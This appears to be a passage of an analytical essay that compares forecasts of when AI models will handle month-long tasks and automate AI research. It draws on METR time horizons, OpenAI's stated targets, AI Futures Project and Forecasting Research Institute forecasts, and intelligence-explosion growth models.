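A projection based on METR's time horizon only needs to add a date, because the measure is already defined for self-contained tasks, mostly in software, at a 50% success rate and with no help after the briefing.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. The number of doublings between them is:

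log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

| Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months (close to the trend since 2023) | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days (close to the original seven-month trend) | 26 months | April 2028 |

The projected dates depend less on the starting value than on the doubling time. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were only six hours, each date would be one doubling time later, or three to seven months.

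Starting from a newer model gives a similar result. GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September 2026 was about a working week, according to the report that Faisal cites. Growing from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about two doublings, or seven months at the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, so a model would reach that horizon around April 2027. However, METR measured the two models on different suites.

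Each doubling of the time a task takes people may not add the same difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier increase between 2023 and early 2025, so projections from trends that include those years may overestimate the pace of future progress.

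The calculation also leaves out reliability. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 3 hours 6 minutes. An 80% horizon of 167 hours is 5.75 doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, models would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks in March 2028, ten months after the 50% date in the table. If each takes 207 days, they would reach it in mid-2029.

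A longer time horizon also does not give a model the context it lacks. A month-long project at a company usually depends on facts and preferences that nobody has written down. It also involves many decisions that software cannot check, and models are still worse at these than at coding. A 167-hour horizon would therefore be evidence about month-long projects with a clear brief and a checkable result, which are a minority of specialists' work.

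### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI has set itself a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its descriptions of the target differ in how much human guidance they allow. Under the plan Sam Altman presented in October 2025, the system would handle entire research projects autonomously, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI described a researcher that works "under human supervision". Fortune (2026) reported that the system would be able to set its own research questions.

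A system that a scientist spends an hour a day correcting could meet the September description but would fail the October one. Something similar happened with OpenAI's earlier goal of an "automated research intern". The company says it met that goal on time, but the definition required only well-defined tasks under human direction, and its agents still needed frequent human intervention on longer tasks.

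### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026.

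In August, the AI Futures Project added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If *u* is the uplift, the method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months

That calculation gives May 2028, but nobody knows the current uplift precisely. With an uplift of 4, the average estimate in an internal survey of Anthropic's staff, it gives September 2027. With an uplift of 1.2, near the top of the range Kokotajlo took from METR's second trial of developers, it gives May 2029.

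This method gave dates similar to those from two others, one based on time horizons and one on AI companies' revenue, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But he chose the parameters for all three, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters but admits that unconscious bias is possible. Its other members were less confident. Brendan Halstead, for example, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

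The group then moved its forecasts much earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

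Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change was in the right direction but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%. Unless someone slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project makes the same substantial assumption. OpenAI has already paused some training after security incidents, so the actual dates could be later even if the technical forecasts are right.

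### What the wider panels expect

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. They estimated when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median estimates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

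METR's trend reaches that point much sooner. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings from Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes, so even at 207 days per doubling, a model would get there around January 2027. The forecasters must have expected either a marked slowdown or difficulty measuring the result.

This forecast depends more on the choice of task than on any difference between the groups. On tasks like METR's, the capability-index estimates that Naam criticises imply that the forecast has already come true. On the work that OpenAI's researchers give their agents, Naam's own estimate is 16 minutes, which would have to double about five times before the forecast came true.

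The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't would put the experts' median in the late 2050s.

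These dates are too late to forecast master's-level work. The 90th-percentile professional is well above that level, and a single occupation where models lag would delay the date. Models could outperform most master's-level specialists in law or finance decades before they qualified as AGI by this definition.

### Months-long research projects by mid-2028

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier date for AI research. It says that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will automate months-long projects in the field by mid-2028. The paper is by 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

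According to a footnote, the date comes from METR's trend, with a doubling time of about three months, but models could meet it at a slower rate. Three working months are about 500 hours, which is 5.4 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Models would reach 500 hours by June 2028 if each doubling took a little over five months, or by early 2029 if each took 207 days. They would still succeed only 50% of the time on tasks of that length, which is a generous standard for calling a project automated.

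The date comes from METR's data, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts draw partly on the same measurements, so the date doesn't independently confirm them. If the tasks in METR's suite are unrepresentative, both forecasts are too early for the same reason.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

One reason progress may slow is the cost of computing power. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer on each problem. Toby Ord argues in a series of essays that both are expensive ways to make models more capable. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

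A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, used a similar argument about budgets to predict that the time horizon would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If reinforcement learning takes 2% of a company's computing budget, the company can increase that spending tenfold by shifting money from elsewhere. Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself.

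METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months shows little sign of such a slowdown, but 2027 will be a better test. Better software can also make up for scarce computing power. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that every four and a half months, software improvements alone halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. But some of those improvements only work well at large scale, so they can't fully replace bigger computers.

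Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text learns too little about how the world behaves to plan well in it.

Even if he is right, a model doesn't need human-level general intelligence to write a good legal memo. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 also suggests that current methods could improve more than critics expected. His objection is stronger for work such as examining a patient or predicting how a negotiation will go, where text records only part of what matters.

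The need to give models context about each organisation could slow progress even if models keep improving. A better model is available to every customer on the day of its release, but each organisation has to connect its own files, write down its standards and decide who may see what. Models can do some of this by reading old records or interviewing staff, as a new employee would, which would considerably reduce the work involved.

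Professional work also provides slower feedback than programming. Chan and colleagues point out that in fields such as biology, models may have to wait for real-world results, which take longer and cost more to get. A law firm may not find out for years whether a contract clause protects its client.

### Reasons to expect faster progress

The main argument for acceleration is that models increasingly help build their successors. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

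Chan and colleagues calculate what might happen if AI did all the research. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. They assume that:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much adding labour helps, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find. Once AI does all the research, labour *E* grows in proportion to software level *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

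The average estimates from three areas of AI research are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of *A* would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

By then, research would be moving more than ten times as fast, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The estimates of λ and β are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for their ratio includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows. Computing power also grew quickly during the years the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If experiments need more computing power as models grow, the available data suggest that software alone can't cause such an acceleration.

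In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that much depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a faster researcher still has to wait for the training to finish.

The calculation also begins only after AI does all the research, so it can't show when that will happen. Until then, the tasks that models do badly take up a growing share of people's time. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

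AI research would also probably be one of the first professions AI could take over. Chan and colleagues explain that the work is almost entirely digital, has many clear measures of success and is done by companies with excellent data on it. Few of these advantages apply to a hospital or a tax office, so the projected date for an automated AI researcher is closer to the earliest date for other specialists than to a typical one.

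### How earlier forecasts turned out

Broad panels have repeatedly underestimated models' test scores. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about future events. AI systems achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Both groups also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions about AI and other risks, so knowledge of the field made little difference overall.

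A later panel also underestimated progress on a benchmark of hard programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the post that the benchmark had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest.

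In the spring 2026 survey, experts expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

Specialists in measuring AI have also underestimated its progress. One group measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because Astra did so well on the tasks.

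Mathematics may have produced a larger surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. An early success is consistent with the forecast, but few of the experts can have expected it within about a year.

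*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%. Lifland's median for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder had been 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 was the better estimate.

This record is a good reason to move the panels' forecasts of test scores earlier, including the 2030 median for eight-hour tasks. It gives little support for moving forecasts about whole occupations by the same amount, because none of these questions measured how much help the models needed.

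### Which forecasts cover work without guidance

| Milestone | Forecast date | Guidance allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success (METR's trend) | January 2027 to April 2028 | Full briefing, no help afterwards |
| Eight-hour tasks, 80% success (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2028 or 2030 | Full briefing, no help afterwards |
| Months-long AI research projects (Chan and colleagues) | Mid-2028 | Not stated, but based on METR's trend |
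| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2047 or 2050 | Not stated |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | Human supervision, amount not stated |
| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Mid-2028 | No software engineers needed |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 | No human researchers needed |

The first four projections are mainly forecasts of skill. Those based on METR's tasks exclude human steering, but still allow people to supply context and check the work. OpenAI's target concerns guidance but doesn't limit how much people can give.

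Only the AI Futures Project's two milestones require models to work without the specialists who now guide them. Even these don't imply that guidance would be useless. A company that would rather give up its engineers than its agents might still get better software by keeping both, and its managers would still decide what to build.

No comparable forecast exists for lawyers, doctors or accountants, and the available data can't support a precise one even for AI research. If the odds that OpenAI's agents complete a four- to eight-hour task without intervention keep growing at their March to October 2026 rate, the agents will complete 80% of such tasks by about September 2027. If the length of task they can complete 80% of the time without intervention instead keeps growing as slowly as it did over the same months, they won't reach that level until the mid-2030s.
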